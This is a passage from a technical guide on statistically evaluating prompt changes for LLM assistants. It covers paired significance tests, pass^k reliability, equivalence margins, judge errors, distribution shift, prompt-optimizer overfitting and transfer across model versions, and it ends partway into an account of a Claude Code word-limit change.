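Running each query five times with each wording reduces the number of queries needed from about 520 to about 310. It also raises the number of model calls from about 1,050 to 3,100, so it makes sense when correct answers are expensive to write and calls are cheap. Even with more runs, the test needs at least about 260 queries. The five answers a query gets with one wording count as one averaged score because they aren't independent.

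Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons of language models, which makes averaging worthwhile. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models' scores must differ by about 11 points to be significantly different if they are treated as separate samples. Pairing the scores lowers that threshold to 8 points, and adding averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Two wordings on one model are often more alike than two models, so the benefit could be larger for prompts.

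In a similar example from Miller with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Because of an arithmetic slip, the paper uses a variance of 1/9 where its assumptions give 1/12. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8, so the extra runs still let the test detect smaller differences.

### Intervals for small test sets

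The interval above relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation fails on small test sets. If an assistant gets 20 of 20 queries right, the usual formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if there were no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, runs from 84% to 100%.

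Simulated scores, for which the true accuracy is known, show how often each method's intervals contain the truth. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain it 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so less often. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, were also too narrow. This held for F1, the measure of tool choice that combines precision and recall. Bayesian intervals, which start from an assumption about which accuracies are plausible and update it with the results, contained the truth about as often as intended.

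Miller recommends the normal formula and considers bootstrapping mostly unnecessary, but assumes many questions. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. A shortfall of 2.5 percentage points at 100 questions is tolerable for most prompt decisions. With 20 or 30 questions, a team should use the Wilson interval for a single score and a Bayesian interval for a difference.

A Bayesian analysis can also give the probability that one wording is better. If any share of improvements among the 48 changed queries, from none to all, is assumed beforehand to be equally likely, then after 30 improvements and 18 regressions, the probability that improvements outnumber regressions in the long run is about 96%. The p-value of 0.11 from the same data sounds much weaker, but it counts surprising results in both directions. The 96% includes the possibility that the gain is too small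 to matter.

### Why an average hides reliability

Two assistants can both average 90% accuracy but differ in how often they succeed on all eight runs of a query. If one has a 90% chance of success on each run of every query, it succeeds on all eight runs for only 0.9⁸ = 43% of queries. If the other always succeeds on 90% of queries and always fails on the rest, it succeeds on all eight runs for 90% of queries.

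Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure that separates these cases. Their benchmark puts an assistant in charge of customer service for a shop or an airline, with a language model playing the customer. They defined pass^k as the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If a task succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate for that task is:

*pass^k* = (ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes) / (ways to choose *k* runs from all *n*)

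For a query with six successes in eight runs, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. Squaring 6/8 gives 56%, and this shortcut overestimates pass^2 on average.

GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved about 61% of the shop tasks in a single run but only about 25% in all eight runs. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, it would have solved only about 2% in all eight, so it must have solved some tasks reliably and others rarely. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran an agent based on GPT-5, a later model, ten times on each desktop task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and every time on about 36%.

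They also used this measure to test a change of wording, rewriting the task instructions to state what would count as success. The table gives results from three runs per task.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, rewritten | pass^3, original | pass^3, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 35.7% | 38.2% |

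For each model, the researchers ran McNemar's test on whether a task succeeded all three times and Wilcoxon's signed-rank test on the number of successes. Kimi's gain was significant only on Wilcoxon's test. The rewrite moved tasks from one success to two, for example, without making many of them succeed all three times. Claude's gain was significant only on McNemar's test. The researchers took the clarifications from the evaluation script, so these gains partly reflect knowledge of the grading that ordinary users couldn't supply.

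If an employee asks a question only once, the wording with the higher accuracy is the better choice. The pass^k score matters more when the assistant does the same job repeatedly without anyone checking, such as drafting a status report every Monday. For that job, *k* = 8 corresponds to two months without a failure.

Newer models have improved less on reliability than on accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. Overall reliability scores rose only slightly over that period, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. So a team shouldn't assume that switching to a stronger model has made its assistant consistent.

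That overall score averages several measures, so it can hide a serious fault. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of it for this reason. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps all the measures separate and sets a minimum acceptable result for each before the runs begin. A team comparing two wordings can do the same, for example by requiring that pass^3 not fall by more than 2 points, whatever happens to accuracy.

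### Testing across paraphrases

Users will phrase the same request in ways the test set doesn't contain. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task and found that models differed a lot in how well they handled them, though most of the models handled tool failures and changed data formats well.

A team can paraphrase each held-out query five times and run both prompt wordings on every version. "Who is Dana's manager?" might become "Who does Dana report to?" and "Dana's boss?" Two useful scores are average accuracy across the paraphrases and worst-case accuracy, which is the share of queries the assistant gets right in all five versions. If the assistant sends only "Dana's boss?" to the wrong tool, that query loses a fifth of a point in the average and the whole point in the worst-case score.

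The second score needs a control because even if every attempt succeeds 90% of the time regardless of phrasing, the assistant will get all five versions right for only 59% of queries. So the team should also run the original phrasing five times. If the original succeeds in all five runs for 75% of queries and the paraphrases for 60%, phrasing probably accounts for the 15-point difference. If both figures are about 60%, the failures come from ordinary run-to-run variation, which teaching the assistant more synonyms won't fix.

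Someone also has to check that the paraphrases keep the original meaning. "Move my meeting to later" and "Move my meeting to later today" have different correct answers, and a model that writes paraphrases can easily add a detail like "today".

### Showing that two wordings are equally good

A team may want to show that nothing got worse, for instance after halving a long prompt to save money. As with Ku's LSAT prompts, a non-significant difference isn't enough to show this. Suppose the team tests the short prompt on 20 queries, and it fixes one answer and breaks three. McNemar's p-value is 0.63, far from significant, but a test this small would detect only a very large drop, and the 95% interval runs from a loss of 29 points to a gain of 9.

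Ku ran an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points. Such a test usually consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss larger than the margin and one to rule out a gain larger than the margin. Both succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. A non-inferiority test uses only the first of these tests. It suits most prompt changes, because a large gain is no reason to reject the cheaper prompt.

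In the worked comparison, the 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 11.7 points. With a margin of 2 points, the new wording is non-inferior, because the data rule out a loss of more than 2. The data don't establish equivalence, because the new wording might be much better. It also isn't significantly better by the planned two-sided test. A one-sided 5% test would find a significant improvement, because the lower end of the interval is just above zero, but switching to that test after seeing the result raises the false-positive rate above 5%.

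These tests need many queries. For non-inferiority with an 80% chance of success, when the wordings really are equally good:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × *share of queries that change* / *margin*²

If 24% of queries change, a test with a margin of 5 points needs about 590 queries, and one with a margin of 2 points needs about 3,700. An equivalence test uses 1.28 instead of 0.84 because both halves of the test have to succeed, which raises these figures to about 820 and 5,100. Singh uses 0.84 for equivalence too, which gives a 60% chance of success instead of the stated 80%, so the paper's sample sizes should be nearly 40% larger. Averaging over several runs reduces the number of queries needed in every case.

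Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model, stored in fewer bits to save memory, was as good as the original. None came with a numerical margin set in advance. A team's claim that a prompt change had "no effect on quality" deserves the same scrutiny.

The choice of equivalence margin can decide the result. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used 635 paired cases and a margin of 5 points fixed beforehand. One cheaper setup passed as equivalent to GPT-5.2. It would have needed a margin of 7 points to pass as equivalent to Claude Opus 4.6, so the paper reports only near-parity with that model. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares puzzles in Korean and English, used a margin of 10 points. Four models showed a significant difference between the languages, of up to 4.8 points, and still passed as equivalent. A difference can be real and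 still smaller than the margin, but few companies would accept an assistant that got 4.8 points worse.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose a margin of 5 points because the best models led a weaker group by 30 to 48, and repeated the tests with margins of 3 and 7. Repeating the tests this way is good practice, but the reason for choosing 5 is less convincing for a product, where the margin should depend on how much the extra errors would harm users.

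### Counting regressions

Many of the 18 regressions in the worked comparison may have nothing to do with the new wording. When the old wording ran twice on 200 queries, 24 results changed. About half of those, 12 queries, would have gone from right to wrong without any edit. So the new wording may have caused only about six of the 18, and a team reading them can't tell which six from a single run.

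In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, ask a larger model ten yes-or-no questions and then revise its answers. To check that this did no harm, they took problems Haiku had already solved and counted how many it now got wrong. They also had Haiku solve the same problems again without asking questions.

| Problems solved the first time | Wrong after a plain rerun | Wrong after the ten questions |
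|---|---|---|
| AIME (39) | 23 (59%) | 27 (69%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (30) | 25 (83%) | 25 (83%) |

Without the rerun, the method would have seemed to ruin most of Haiku's correct answers. The rerun shows that Haiku had mostly been lucky the first time. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in five, the problem enters a set of correct answers only when the model happens to succeed, and the model then fails four out of five later attempts.

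Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the regressions roughly match Haiku's own inconsistency. That conclusion is fair for these two sets, although four extra failures out of 39 could also be a small real effect. They don't report a plain rerun for the six easier sets, where up to 11% of solved problems went wrong after the questions, so the cause of those failures is unknown.

A net accuracy score can hide changes in individual answers. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, and the share of answers that changed was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. In 145 of the comparisons, the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. A team that reports "no change in accuracy" may still have lost correct answers that particular users relied on.

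To find the regressions that the new wording caused, the team can run both wordings five more times on each of the 18 queries and ignore the runs that flagged them. A query that succeeds all five times with the old wording and at most once with the new one is almost certainly a real regression. If the wording made no difference, this result would occur less than 1% of the time, whatever the query's success rate. This check can't find regressions that the first run missed, so the team should repeat every query, not only the flagged ones, for actions where a mistake could do serious harm. It should then sort the confirmed regressions by severity, because one that sends invitations for the wrong meeting can matter more than several that leave out a job title.

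### Checking the judge

All these calculations assume the judge's verdicts are correct, but the answer key itself can be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, and the models' accuracy was clearly higher on the 26. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, uses corrected versions of the shop and airline tasks.

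When the judge is a language model, the team should compare its verdicts with those of a person who knows the subject. Overall agreement is a poor measure because, as OpenAI points out, if 95% of answers are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with the expert 95% of the time and never finds a failure. OpenAI recommends separately measuring the share of bad answers the judge fails and the share of good answers it passes, once at the end, on examples that nobody used to tune the judge. Estimating the first share precisely takes many bad answers. If the judge catches 32 of 40, the true rate could be from about 65% to 90%. A random sample of 200 answers may contain only ten bad ones, so the team should collect extra bad answers.

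If the two rates are the same for both wordings, the judge shrinks the gain by a known factor:

*gain according to the judge* = (*share of bad answers failed* + *share of good answers passed* − 1) × *real gain*

A judge that fails 80% of bad answers and passes 95% of good ones shrinks a real gain of 6 points to 4.5, which makes the gain harder to detect but doesn't create a false one. A false gain can appear when the new wording changes the judge's error rate. Suppose 30% of answers are wrong under both wordings, but answers from the new wording sound more assured, and the judge catches 70% of the bad ones instead of 80%. The score rises by 3 points although no answer has improved. The team should therefore check the judge separately on answers from each wording.

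In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, one judge rated Haiku's revised answers from 1 to 10 without seeing the correct answer, and accepted those that scored 7 or more. On hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted an answer to about half of the questions, but only 1.3% of the questions ended with a correct answer. A model often can't grade answers to a problem it can't solve, so a team should be most suspicious of its judge on its hardest queries.

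Human and model judges may also favour answers that are longer, more neatly laid out or more confident. A team can test for a preference for length by padding answers of known quality with sentences that add nothing and checking whether the scores rise. If they do, and the new wording makes answers 40% longer, the measured gain may come from length, and the team needs other evidence that the answers are better.

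A blind comparison usually works better than a score for answers with no single correct form, such as summaries or draft emails. The rater sees the user's request and two answers in random order, without knowing which wording produced which. If the rater is a model, it should see each pair twice, once in each order, and the team should record a tie if its choice changes with the order. The team can then apply McNemar's test to the wins and losses. In 100 pairs with 38 wins, 22 losses and 40 ties, the p-value is about 0.05.

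Hiding the labels stops a rater from favouring the wording they wrote, but raters can still see the length and style of the answers. The team can check whether the preference holds among pairs of similar length. Raters also need to check the facts first, because the more polished of two summaries can give the wrong date for a meeting.

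## Whether gains hold on other kinds of query and on other models

A held-out set from the team's own log can't show whether a gain will hold for queries from a new office in Lyon or on a new model. Adding more queries from the same log makes the estimate of the gain more precise but doesn't solve this problem. The generalization bounds also apply only if the source of the queries doesn't change.

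*TextReg* shows that testing prompts only on queries like those used to tune them can be misleading. In its experiments, TextGrad, the optimizer that rewrites prompts from written critiques, tuned prompts on logic puzzles about three objects. On held-out puzzles of the same size, its prompts scored 92.2%, compared with 91.0% for the starting prompt. On puzzles with five objects, they averaged 49.8%, while a plain request to think step by step averaged 55.2%. The larger puzzles were given to different models, which accounts for part of the drop, but a team that tested only on three-object puzzles would have adopted TextGrad's prompts without learning that they did worse than the plain request on larger puzzles.

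### Building a shifted test set

The team behind the workplace assistant can build most shifted sets from its own log:

- For later dates, it sorts the log by time, tunes on the older queries and tests on those that arrived after the last edit.
- For other user groups, it keeps one office or department out of tuning altogether.
- For harder variants, it tunes on single requests and tests on messages that combine two or three of them. If the requests don't affect each other, the known answers to the parts still apply.
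- For unseen topics, it removes every query about, say, travel expenses from the tuning sets and tests on those.

Each set should change one thing at a time, or the team won't know which change caused a failure. The team also has to run both wordings on each set, because a lower score on harder queries doesn't mean that the gain has disappeared. In this invented example, both wordings lose 20 points and the gain stays the same:

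| | Same source | Two requests per message |
|---|---|---|
| Old wording | 70% | 50% |
| New wording | 76% | 56% |
| **Gain** | **6 points** | **6 points** |

Measuring a change in the gain takes more data than measuring the gain itself. In the worked comparison on 200 queries, the 6-point gain had a standard error of 3.44 points. The difference between the gains on two sets of that size has a standard error of √2 × 3.44 = 4.9 points, so a team would usually fail to notice if the gain disappeared on the second set. Detecting that 80% of the time would take about 1,050 queries in each set, and a team with only a few hundred can detect only large reversals.

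Like any held-out set, a shifted set works only once, so the team will need new ones. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* takes its puzzles from Lichess, a public chess site, and its scripts can build new sets from newer games at a chosen difficulty. The site's ratings reflect how often people fail a puzzle, but they also predict difficulty for language models. With each extra 200 rating points, the models' odds of success fell by 28% on puzzles of one or two moves and by 55% on longer ones.

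### How prompts gather narrow rules

An optimizer that works from failures tends to add text about those failures. *TextReg* illustrates this with two rules for a model that counts objects. The broad rule is "List each item in the input one by one before producing the final count." The narrow rule is "When the input mentions tomatoes, count them as vegetables, not fruits." The narrow rule may fix one training question, but it doesn't help with a question about chairs, and the operator pays to include it in the prompt for every query.

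TextGrad's prompts for two kinds of puzzle grew from 41 tokens to 351 over 12 rounds. Accuracy on harder versions of the puzzles, averaged over two models, fell from 42.0% to 39.8%.

The researchers define a prompt's inefficiency as its length times its narrowness:

*inefficiency* = *length in tokens* × (1 − *average scope of its rules*)

A rule's scope is its average relevance, from 0 to 1, over all the inputs the prompt should handle. A prompt's inefficiency is its length in tokens times one minus the average scope of its rules. A 60-token prompt with three rules of scope 1, 0.9 and 0.8 has an average scope of 0.9, so its inefficiency is 60 × 0.1 = 6. If an optimizer adds five 15-token rules, each relevant to 2% of queries, the prompt grows to 135 tokens and its average scope falls to 0.35. Its inefficiency rises to 135 × 0.65, or about 88.

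This number would make a poor target on its own. Adding the ten-token sentence "Think carefully about every question before you answer it" would lower it from 88 to 84, even if the sentence had no effect. A rule against deleting a batch of messages without asking also counts as narrow because it applies to few requests, yet it may be the most important sentence in the prompt.

TextReg, the researchers' own optimizer, never calculates the number. It uses rougher signals, in three stages:

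1. It filters the critiques. A language model labels each proposed correction as a general rule, a patch for one case, or a matter of style, and keeps only the general rules. To decide, it considers the examples that prompted the correction and a running list of accepted rules, with a count of how often each has come up.
2. It checks the last rewrite. If the prompt grew by more than 20%, the program asks for a more compact version. If a language model judges that the rules became narrower, the program asks for more general ones.
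3. It rewrites the prompt. The corrections take priority, and the requests for brevity and generality affect only how the optimizer words them. A narrow rule that the task needs can therefore stay.

Before adding a rule, a team that revises prompts by hand can count how many development queries it applies to, rather than guess as in the first stage. If the rule applies to only one query in 60, the team should look for a broader rule or leave the original out, unless the error would do serious harm.

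### Large maximum gains and smaller averages

The researchers tuned prompts on three tasks using Qwen2.5-7B, then tested them on related tasks with four other small models from 2024. One task was ordering puzzles, in which the model works out a sequence from clues. Another was swap puzzles, in which it tracks who holds which object after a series of exchanges. The puzzles had three objects during tuning and five or seven in the tests. The third task was GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and its prompts were tested on two other arithmetic sets, SVAMP and MultiArith. The comparison included REVOLVE, an optimizer that follows how the model's answers change from round to round. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four models.

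| Test | Plain step-by-step prompt | TextGrad | REVOLVE | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering, 5 objects | 55.2 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 56.9 |
| Ordering, 7 objects | 49.3 | 46.1 | 46.4 | 51.5 |
| Swaps, 5 objects | 56.5 | 59.4 | 62.3 | 68.4 |
| Swaps, 7 objects | 52.0 | 57.7 | 58.8 | 64.1 |
| SVAMP | 87.4 | 84.5 | 86.2 | 87.0 |
| MultiArith | 95.6 | 93.3 | 95.3 | 95.7 |
| **Average** | **66.0** | **65.1** | **66.8** | **70.6** |

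The paper highlights gains for TextReg of up to 11.8 points over TextGrad and 16.5 over REVOLVE, but the average gains are 5.5 and 3.8 points. Both maxima come from Phi-3.5-Mini on the ordering puzzles, mostly because the other optimizers made the prompt worse. With five objects, TextReg's prompts scored 57.9%, 0.9 points above the plain prompt's 57.0%, while TextGrad's scored 46.1%. With seven objects, TextReg's prompts scored 55.2%, 4.7 points above the plain prompt's 50.5%, while REVOLVE's scored 38.7%.

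TextReg gained an average of 4.6 points over the plain prompt. Nearly all of that came from the swap puzzles, where it gained about 12 points. It gained about 2 points on the ordering puzzles and nothing on arithmetic.

Part of TextReg's lead over TextGrad came from making more calls to GPT-4o, 174 per run compared with TextGrad's 84. When the researchers gave TextGrad 180 calls, using the extra ones to choose among eight candidate rewrites at each step, TextReg's average lead on the four puzzle tests fell from 7.0 points to 2.3. Keeping prompts short isn't enough to match TextReg. Penalizing length alone raised TextGrad's average by only 2.3 points, and REVOLVE's prompts did worse than TextReg's even though they ended up shorter.

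Each of these tests changed the model as well as the puzzles. When the researchers both tuned and tested prompts on Llama-3-8B, TextGrad scored 47.6% on the seven-object swaps, up from 38.0% with prompts tuned on Qwen. TextReg's score rose from 48.3% to 50.8%, so its lead shrank from 10.3 points to 3.2. Much of TextGrad's shortfall on Llama-3-8B therefore came from the change of model. Phi-3.5-Mini didn't show the same pattern. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, TextReg led by only 1.0 to 2.2 points across the four puzzle tests.

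TextReg's caution had a small cost. On new three-object puzzles, its prompts averaged about two points less than TextGrad's.

### Training on one set of problems and testing on another

In *TRPrompt*, Nica, Zakazov and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write a separate prompt for each mathematics question, using written critiques as the training signal. They trained it on one dataset and tested it on others. GSMHard is a harder version of GSM8K, and MATH contains more advanced problems. The table gives accuracy in percent.

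| Test questions | "Let's think step by step" | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on GSMHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.6 | 84.5 | – | 83.1 |
| GSMHard | 28.0 | 31.8 | 27.7 | – |
| MATH | 39.4 | 41.4 | 37.2 | 39.4 |

Training on a different dataset lowered scores by 1.4 to 4.2 points, which is large compared with the gains. On GSMHard, a lead of 3.8 points over the standard phrase became a deficit of 0.3, or one question out of 319. On MATH, a lead of 2.0 points became a tie or a deficit of about 2. As Nica and colleagues emphasize, their method generalized better to MATH than two rival methods, but one fixed sentence did at least as well and needed no training.

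They also write that every method lost accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, but their results contain an exception. Prompt-OIRL, which picks one of six handwritten prompts for each question, did better in three of four tests when trained on a different dataset. Choosing from a fixed list leaves little room to absorb details of the training problems. But its accuracy on MATH was never above 26.5%, far below that of the standard phrase, so a method can keep its accuracy on new datasets and still be a bad choice.

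### From chess puzzles to chess games

A team often tunes an assistant on one part of a job and hopes that the whole job improves. The chess benchmark tests whether it does. Its optimizers tuned prompts on 559 puzzles, starting from the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." Three models that had improved on new puzzles then played up to ten moves against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. Each model started from ten positions and played each three times, with the original prompt and with its best tuned prompt.

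They scored each legal move the model chose by its regret, the difference in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) between Stockfish's evaluations of the best move and of the model's move. The puzzle scores in the table are averages over three tuning runs with the model's best optimizer.

| Model | New puzzles solved | Mean regret | Median regret | Checkmated, out of 30 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% → 33.9% | 56 → 53 | 8 → 8 | 0 → 0 |
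| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% → 16.3% | 4,608 → 4,517 | 47 → 33 | 9 → 6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5% → 10.4% | 7,094 → 7,030 | 71 → 48 | 14 → 9 |

None of the reductions in mean regret is statistically significant, but for the two weaker models the test was unlikely to detect a real reduction. A move that allows a forced checkmate adds thousands of centipawns of regret, so a few blunders dominate the mean. Even before tuning, DeepSeek's mean regret varied between runs with a standard deviation of 739. The two models' median regret fell, and so did the number of games they lost by checkmate, from 23 to 15 out of 60. That is encouraging, but with so few games it could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the puzzle prompts helped.

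The benefit will probably be only partial, because a chess puzzle guarantees that a winning move exists, while most positions in a game offer none. Advice to look first at checks and captures therefore suits puzzles better than quiet positions. An office assistant can have the same problem. If the staff handbook answers every test question, a team can tune the prompt so that the assistant always gives an answer, and it will then answer wrongly when an employee asks about something the handbook doesn't cover.

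### Moving a prompt to another model

The chess researchers also ran the best prompt from each of seven models, unchanged, on the other seven models in their group of eight. Of the 49 transfers, 31 raised puzzle accuracy, 16 lowered it and two left it the same.

The prompt tuned for Jev 1.13 improved all seven other models, by 0.18 to 3.10 points. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, a higher average than any optimizer achieved when tuning for DeepSeek directly. The prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on the model it was tuned for but made five of the seven others worse.

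The most likely explanation is the content of the prompts. Flash Lite's three best optimizers all relied heavily on solved puzzles, which made up about 78% of the text in the top optimizer's prompts. Solved puzzles don't suit every model. An optimizer that added only solved puzzles raised Flash Lite from 26.3% to 32.4% but lowered GPT-5.6 Luna from 31.7% to 23.2%. Jev's best optimizer was GEPA, which mainly wrote chess advice. Unlike the other models, Jev chooses from a list of legal moves instead of writing text, so it can't make a formatting error. Tuning could therefore raise its score only by improving its choice of move, and better advice on that could help any model.

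Nobody tested this explanation, which could be done, for instance, by removing the examples from Flash Lite's prompt. The result may also be partly luck. If every transfer had the same 63% chance of helping, at least one of seven prompts would help all seven other models about a quarter of the time. Jev's smallest gain, 0.18 points, amounts to a single puzzle. The researchers also chose the prompts by their scores on the same test puzzles, which exaggerates the gains on the models the prompts were tuned for.

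*APO-DD* (Takada, Okatsu and colleagues, 2026) tested a change of topic and a change of model separately. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, had to sort messages from a busy group chat into the overlapping conversations they belonged to. An optimizer adapted from GEPA could edit the instructions, the layout of the chat text, or both. The tuning used a support channel for the Ubuntu operating system, and the score was an average of seven measures, with a maximum of 100.

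The best tuned layout listed the participants in each conversation and marked later messages as context only. It scored 68.7 on new messages from the Ubuntu channel, compared with 57.5 for the best handwritten prompt. On chats from Slack, the same two setups scored 66.9 and 62.4, so the gain shrank from 11.2 points to 4.5. On channels about other topics, the tuned layout again scored highest, at 67.9, but the untuned starting prompt scored 66.8 with a simpler method of sorting messages.

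Takada and colleagues then ran the prompts on another small model, Gemma-4-12B. The layout edits had helped Qwen on the Ubuntu channel with all four sorting methods, but with most of those methods Gemma did worse than it had with the starting prompt. The instruction edits had helped Qwen less consistently, yet they improved Gemma's score with every method for which the optimizer had found an edit. The optimizer ran only once per setting, so another run could change this pattern. The best layout's gains did hold on new topics, so a team can't treat success on one kind of shift, such as new topics, as evidence about another, such as a new model.

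### New versions of the same model

Vendors regularly retire models, so even a team that never plans to switch will eventually have to move its prompt to a new one. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared older and newer models on 195 programming tasks. It started with a plain request and tested four additions: two examples of correct input and output, an instruction to think step by step, worked examples of right and wrong reasoning, and an instruction to reason in code. The table shows how many more tasks the models solved with each addition than with the plain request, averaged over three runs. Each cell gives the older model first.

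| Models | Two examples | Step by step | Right and wrong reasoning | Reason in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo → GPT-4o | +8.3 → +2.3 | −1.0 → −1.7 | +6.7 → +7.7 | −6.0 → −2.7 |
| Qwen2 7B → Qwen2.5 7B | −4.0 → +1.7 | −2.3 → −1.0 | −3.7 → +4.7 | +0.3 → −1.3 |
| Mistral 7B → Mistral Large | +7.3 → +9.3 | +6.7 → −3.0 | +4.3 → +9.7 | +5.3 → −3.3 |

Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the usefulness of a prompting technique changes from older to newer models, and that it changes differently in each model family. Newer GPT models benefit less from examples, perhaps because they already infer what the examples would show, while the newer Qwen model benefits more.

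Most of these differences are too small to support such a specific conclusion. If an addition changes the result on a tenth of the tasks, chance alone will typically move the total by about four tasks. An earlier study of the same 195 tasks found that examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 3.9 points. Rudyk and colleagues found a gain of about 1.2 points for the same model, a discrepancy nearly as large as the decline they report between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The Mistral models also differ so much in size that going from one to the other is hardly a routine update. All six models date from 2024 or earlier. The results do show that a technique's benefit on one version is weak evidence that it will help the next.

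In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) used far more data and newer models. They had models grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3, and counted how often the grade exactly matched a person's. They tested two fixed prompts on successive versions from six model families. UMBRELA explains the criteria and the steps to follow, then has the model grade the passage directly. EXAM has the model check whether the passage answers a list of questions about the query, and the grade is derived from the results.

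Newer versions were not consistently better judges, and an upgrade could reverse the order of the two prompts. These are the results on the 2019 test collection:

| Prompt | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| UMBRELA | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| EXAM | 39.0% | 45.1% |

A team that had compared the prompts on GPT-4o Mini would have chosen UMBRELA, which was 17 points better. After the upgrade, UMBRELA would have been 9 points worse than the alternative. The order also reversed on the 2020 collection.

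Yu and colleagues also counted regressions from one version to the next. For the upgrade from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini with UMBRELA, they report a regression rate of 28.0% and describe it as over a quarter of the older model's correct grades. But accuracy fell by 20 to 22 points, and losing 28% of the correct grades would lower it by only about 16. The 28.0% must therefore be a share of all grades, which means that the upgrade lost nearly half of the correct ones.

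Better totals could also hide new errors. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 raised UMBRELA's accuracy by 13 to 17 points, yet 6.7% of all grades went from right to wrong, more than a quarter of those Llama 3 had gotten right. The smallest such loss the paper highlights was 2.3% of all grades, between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. Some of that could be variation between runs. Repeated runs of the Gemini models produced nearly identical totals, but the paper doesn't report how many individual grades changed.

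To find causes, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the old and new reasoning for thousands of regressions between Gemini versions. With UMBRELA, the most common fault was giving too much weight to one aspect of the passage (31.3%). With EXAM, 33.3% of regressions came from treating slightly relevant passages as irrelevant, and in 18.3% the model reasoned soundly but gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. These percentages are rough, because the researchers checked only 50 of the classifications by hand and the classifier was one of the models under study. Still, the newer versions often seem to have understood the passages but applied the same criteria differently.

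### What separates the edits that carry over

A prompt's length is a poor guide to how well it works, and the content of an edit matters more. TextGrad's prompts got longer as they got worse on harder puzzles, but the chess prompts show the opposite pattern. The best optimizer for Flash Lite produced prompts of about 930 characters, and the best one for Jev produced prompts roughly three times as long.

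An edit is more likely to help with other queries if it applies to most of them. The procedure for counting items, for example, works for chairs as well as tomatoes. To carry over to other models, an edit has a better chance if it explains the task instead of compensating for one model's tendencies. Takada and colleagues edited the instructions to tell the model to check who had been talking to whom and not to rely on shared keywords alone, which is sound advice for anyone reading a chat. There is no such general reason to use a layout that one model happens to handle well.

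Solved puzzles given as examples hurt several chess models, but in the programming experiment, two examples helped five of the six models. Each programming task came with examples of its own correct behaviour, which could settle questions that the written request left open. A solved chess puzzle contains no information about the next position. It can only show the model what an answer looks like or steer it toward a certain way of playing, and models differ in whether they need that.

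The evidence also conflicts on whether clear instructions still work when moved to another model. They carried over from Qwen to Gemma, but UMBRELA's criteria were just as explicit, and GPT-5 Mini applied them much less accurately than its predecessor did. This is possibly because the relevance task requires choosing between adjacent grades, and written criteria leave the boundary partly open to interpretation. A rule such as "Contractors have no manager on record" leaves much less to interpret.

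A team can prepare for a change of model by dividing its prompt into two parts, one for facts about the company and definitions of a correct answer, and the other for examples, layout and advice on how to reason. When the model changes, the team can first test the prompt without the second part. If accuracy holds up, it can drop that part and stop paying for the extra text. The first part still needs testing, especially where the model has to make a fine judgement.

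## Releasing a new wording and watching it in use

A wording can pass every test a team runs and still cause problems in use, because users do things the tests don't cover. Anthropic described such a case in April 2026, along with two unrelated faults that had made complaints about the same product hard to explain.

### The word limit in Claude Code

Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write more than its predecessor. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem published on April 23, the extra text helped on hard problems but used more tokens. Anthropic therefore added a limit to Claude Code's standing instructions: 25 words for text between tool calls and 100 for final responses, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic found no regressions in several weeks of internal testing and a set of evaluations, and shipped the limit with the new model on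 April 16.

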